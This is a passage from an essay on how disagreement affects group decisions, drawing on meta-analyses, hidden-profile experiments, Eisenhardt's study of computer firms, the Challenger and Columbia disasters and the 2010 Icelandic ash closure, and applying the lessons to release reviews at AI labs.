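| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| de Wit | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 |

In the 2012 analysis, the correlation between disagreement about the work and performance was 0.09 across 19 samples of top management teams, compared with −0.21 across 22 samples of teams lower down. However, the figure for top teams was too small to rule out zero, and Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between top teams and others. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2017), a meta-analysis of research on top managers, concludes that firms have not yet gained value from their managers' different views. An AI lab therefore shouldn't assume that its executives handle disagreement unusually well.

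The evidence about personal conflict is more consistent. In all three analyses, disagreement about the work had a worse association with performance when it tended to accompany personal conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found that its correlation with performance was −0.10 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were weakly linked and −0.35 where they were strongly linked. One likely reason is that people who feel attacked think less flexibly. An engineer who hears "your filter doesn't work" as a comment on her competence may spend the meeting defending herself instead of asking which prompts got through.

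In the 2012 analysis, teams that disagreed more about the work performed no worse on average, but their members trusted each other less and were less satisfied. This matters for a lab because the same people have to review the next model together.

### Why the correlations don't show cause

The studies in the 2003 analysis observed conflict but didn't induce it, so they can't establish that conflict made teams do worse. De Dreu and Weingart point out that poor performance may instead cause conflict. A failing team is under stress, has reason to question its plan, and may look for someone to blame.

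People may remember more arguments after a bad quarter than after a good one. Yuan and colleagues found some signs of this problem. The correlation between conflict and performance was more negative when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured both at the same time.

A third factor, such as the difficulty of the task, can also distort the apparent effect of disagreement. Suppose there are 100 teams with easy projects, of which 20 argue a lot, and 100 teams with hard projects, of which 80 argue a lot. Arguing raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% on an easy project and from 30% to 40% on a hard one. Overall, 50 of the 100 teams that argue succeed, compared with 70 of the 100 quiet teams. The teams that argue do worse because most of them have hard projects, even though arguing improved each team's chances.

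AI labs probably have the same problem. Staff are likely to argue more about a model with worrying test results than about a minor update, so heavily debated releases could have more problems afterwards even if the debate made each of them safer. To find out what disagreement does, researchers have to create it, or at least compare groups working on the same task.

### When each person knows something different

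Psychologists have studied group decisions using hidden profiles, problems in which the group has enough information to find the best answer but no single member does. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of his rivals had four of each. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose him.

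In other groups, each of the four members read about all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Together, they still knew all eight. The researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information. Yet only 18% of these groups chose him, and discussion made him slightly less popular.

Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Stasser and Titus found that after the discussion, members of these groups remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand.

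Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave two members reasons to prefer one weaker candidate and two others reasons to prefer the second. The disagreement made no significant difference. The few groups that found the best candidate all had at least two members who already favoured him.

A 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had a more hopeful result. They asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline, again with the best candidate's strengths divided among the members. They assigned students to groups by the preferences each had formed from their own information, so the disagreements were sincere.

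| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

A dissenter can be useful even when she is wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group that agreed compared preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts.

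The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is less certain than that of a correct one. The difference between 7% and 26% only just passed the usual statistical test, and the 1985 experiment found no such benefit. Even with a correct dissenter, more than a third of the groups chose badly. Sharing the information helped far more than disagreement did, as every group that started with all the facts got the answer right.

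An assigned devil's advocate can also help groups solve such problems, according to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, though at the cost of more personal conflict.

A release review resembles a hidden profile. One tester may know about a jailbreak that works one time in twenty, a security engineer may know that the monitoring system misses short sessions, and a product manager may know that a large customer plans to run thousands of short sessions a day. None of these facts alone would alarm the person who knows it. If all three start by saying they support the release, the meeting may end before anyone puts the facts together.

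### Consensus with qualification

A company doesn't have time to discuss every release until everyone agrees. Eisenhardt (1989) studied how top managers at eight microcomputer firms made important decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. The four teams that decided quickly had at least as much conflict as the four slow ones, but they had a way to end it.

All four fast teams used a method that one executive called "consensus with qualification". The whole team first tries to reach agreement. If it can't, the chief executive makes the choice after hearing everyone's views, often together with the executive responsible for that area. At a firm Eisenhardt calls Forefront, some executives wanted a new product to answer a competitor, some thought it would take engineers away from a better one, and others wanted to extend an existing product. After several meetings the chief executive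 decided, and not all the vice-presidents agreed with him.

The slow teams often waited for agreement that didn't come. Executives at a firm called Presidential debated for a year whether to develop a product with an American partner. They decided only after several vice-presidents who opposed the partnership had left the company, which made the partnership the only option left. One executive said that operating by consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". Executives at Omicron, another slow firm, also agreed on one decision only after its main opponent had left.

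Giving one person all the power did not make decisions faster. The chief executive of a firm called Alpha worked mostly alone on a new product for about a year. His team then rejected his first idea, and with the annual meeting less than a month away, he chose another without consulting them. The deadline ended the delay, but nobody had seriously analysed the choice.

More analysis doesn't always end an argument. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”* reports that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, which sometimes has little effect on the decision. People who want different outcomes can keep asking for studies because each study delays a decision that would go against one of them.

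Eisenhardt's evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only eight firms. If the method were unrelated to speed, the chance that the four firms using it would be exactly the four fast ones is only one in 70. But she developed her explanation from these same firms, so they can't also serve as a test of it. A year earlier, *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* had drawn its hypotheses from four firms in the same industry. The fast firms in the 1989 study also performed better, though Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous because many other things affect performance.

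The stakes were also lower. A computer firm that chose the wrong product lost money and usually found out within a year or two. When a decision could kill people, what the decision-maker hears beforehand matters more.

### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch of Challenger would be unusually cold. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and cold rubber is slower to fill a gap. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past some of the rings and left more soot than on any other flight. In a conference call with NASA that evening, with the overnight forecast well below freezing, the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

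NASA managers pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, so damage did not seem to depend on temperature. But this comparison left out the flights with no damage. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster included them. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. The information existed before the launch, but nobody compiled it during the call.

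The engineers also faced a reversed burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that a launch would be safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time they had to prove it would be unsafe. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is too weak to settle the question, so the reversal may have mattered more than any of the charts.

One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes but talked privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that the managers had stopped listening. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present chose to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote.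 When they rejoined the call and announced this, nobody objected.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a manager in Utah signed it. McDonald kept arguing against the launch, but the NASA managers he spoke to considered the matter closed at their level. Neither the head of the shuttle programme nor the official who made the final launch decision heard that Thiokol had originally said no. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

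Sincere dissenters, a deadline and a known decider are not enough to produce a good decision, since the Challenger launch had all three. The two officials who could have stopped the launch received a recommendation that left out the disagreement behind it. A recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership could leave out a split within the group in the same way.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the shuttle's O-ring problem back through years of ordinary engineering reviews, rejecting the popular explanation that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings. When it did on early flights, engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was still enough margin and approved the next flight. Each safe return made that amount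 of damage seem normal, and a little more then seemed acceptable too, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

Her account also helps explain why the engineers lost the argument. They had approved earlier flights with damaged rings, so they had to reverse their own reasoning in a few hours. NASA expected numbers, and Boisjoly could say only that the cold was a move "away from goodness". He was right, but an organisation that accepts only quantified evidence of risk will tend to dismiss a warning about conditions it has never measured.

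### Columbia

Seventeen years later, during the launch of another shuttle, Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which NASA had pictures. It was not supposed to come off, but every shuttle hit before had landed safely, so managers came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Vaughan's account fitted Columbia so well that the investigators used it in their report.

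Thiokol's engineers had at least been able to present evidence and make a formal recommendation. The NASA engineers assessing the foam strike in 2003 didn't know how badly it had damaged the wing, so they asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The head of the team managing the flight tried to find out who needed the pictures by asking several colleagues, but not the engineers, and then cancelled the request. The engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous to get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it.

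One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it to the managers. The shuttle was already in orbit, so he had no launch to oppose, and it would come home unless somebody acted. It broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The investigators thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, though with difficulty, if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. NASA's later dissent procedure gives someone like Rocha a formal way to take a disagreement to the next level of management.

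For an AI lab, the closest parallel to Columbia is a test that nobody runs. If a manager refuses a tester's request for three more weeks to run it, there is no finding to overrule, and the record of the release may contain no sign of dissent.

### When caution stalls

Disagreement can also keep an organisation from taking a risk that is worth taking. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent a cloud of ash over Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways plane temporarily lost all four engines this way over Indonesia. The international guidance was to avoid ash altogether, because engine makers had never agreed on how much was safe.

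Authorities therefore closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights, which affected some ten million passengers, and an industry body estimated the lost revenue at $1.7 billion. Several airlines ran test flights without passengers and found no damage. They demanded that the authorities reopen the airspace, but a few successful flights could not show that thousands would be safe.

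The argument ended on 20 April, when Britain's aviation regulator announced a limit of two milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, which the engine makers would accept. Flights resumed, and the ash caused no crashes. The first days of the closure may still have been justified, because scientists later found that the early ash was unusually sharp and abrasive. But much of the delay was avoidable. Experts had known for years that there was no agreed limit, and the people involved set one in less than a week once the harm from not having one became obvious.

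Engine makers had little reason to name a limit earlier, because a maker that did so could be blamed for a crash, while airlines and passengers would pay for a closure. A reviewer at an AI lab who has to declare a safeguard good enough is in a similar position. If nobody has defined "good enough" before the review, each reviewer can reasonably leave that judgment to someone else.

### Which of these conditions AI labs have

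In these studies and cases, disagreement was most useful when people knew different things, sincerely held different views and could argue without it becoming personal. Knowing who would decide, and by when, helped keep arguments from dragging on. From what outsiders can see, labs have more of the conditions that make decisions fast than of those that make them good.

Testers, security engineers and product staff at AI labs have different information about a release, and secrecy keeps some of it separate even inside the company. Disagreement among them could therefore be very valuable, but the experiments suggest that people won't pool what they know just because they are in the same meeting. Anthropic's practice of sending internal feedback to its executives helps, but only if someone has written the awkward information down.

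Labs also have sincere dissenters, such as the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update in April 2025, but they may not have enough of them. People who join a lab have already decided that building frontier models is acceptable, and some who change their minds leave. A team whose members all start from the same mistaken belief is like the groups in the 2006 experiment that found the right answer 7% of the time.

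Outsiders can't measure personal conflict in labs, but the testimony about OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 is worrying. The dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review was also a dispute over whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the truth about it. Once a disagreement about procedure involves someone's honesty, people can't concede the procedural point without seeming to concede the personal one too. The meta-analyses associate this mix of procedural and personal conflict with the worst results, though they can't establish that it causes them.

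Most labs have a known decider, which gives them the second step of consensus with qualification, where a leader decides if the group can't agree. The fast computer firms also took the first step, in which the group tries to reach agreement, and their chief executives heard the argument themselves. A chief executive who reads only a committee's conclusion can still decide quickly, but misses much of the information that came out in the discussion.

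Labs also have plenty of deadlines, perhaps too many, as OpenAI's one week of tests on GPT-4o suggests. The public record contains several complaints about rushed reviews but no clear case of a lab holding back a safe model for a year while staff argued about it. Such a case might never become public, and the voting models suggest that the risk of one will grow if labs give more people a veto. For now, though, labs are shorter of time to follow up surprising results than of deadlines that force a decision.

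Feedback is the most obviously missing condition. Staff can learn from experience whose warnings about jailbreaks to trust, but not whose warnings about catastrophes, so departures from safety standards can come to seem normal. A company that releases a model with a known gap in its monitoring and sees no disaster may find the same gap easier to accept in a more capable model. Outsiders can't tell how far this has happened, but the reasoning would look sensible at every step, as it did at NASA.

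The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around one in 100. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster gave almost no evidence about which estimate was right, because even if the engineers were correct, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.
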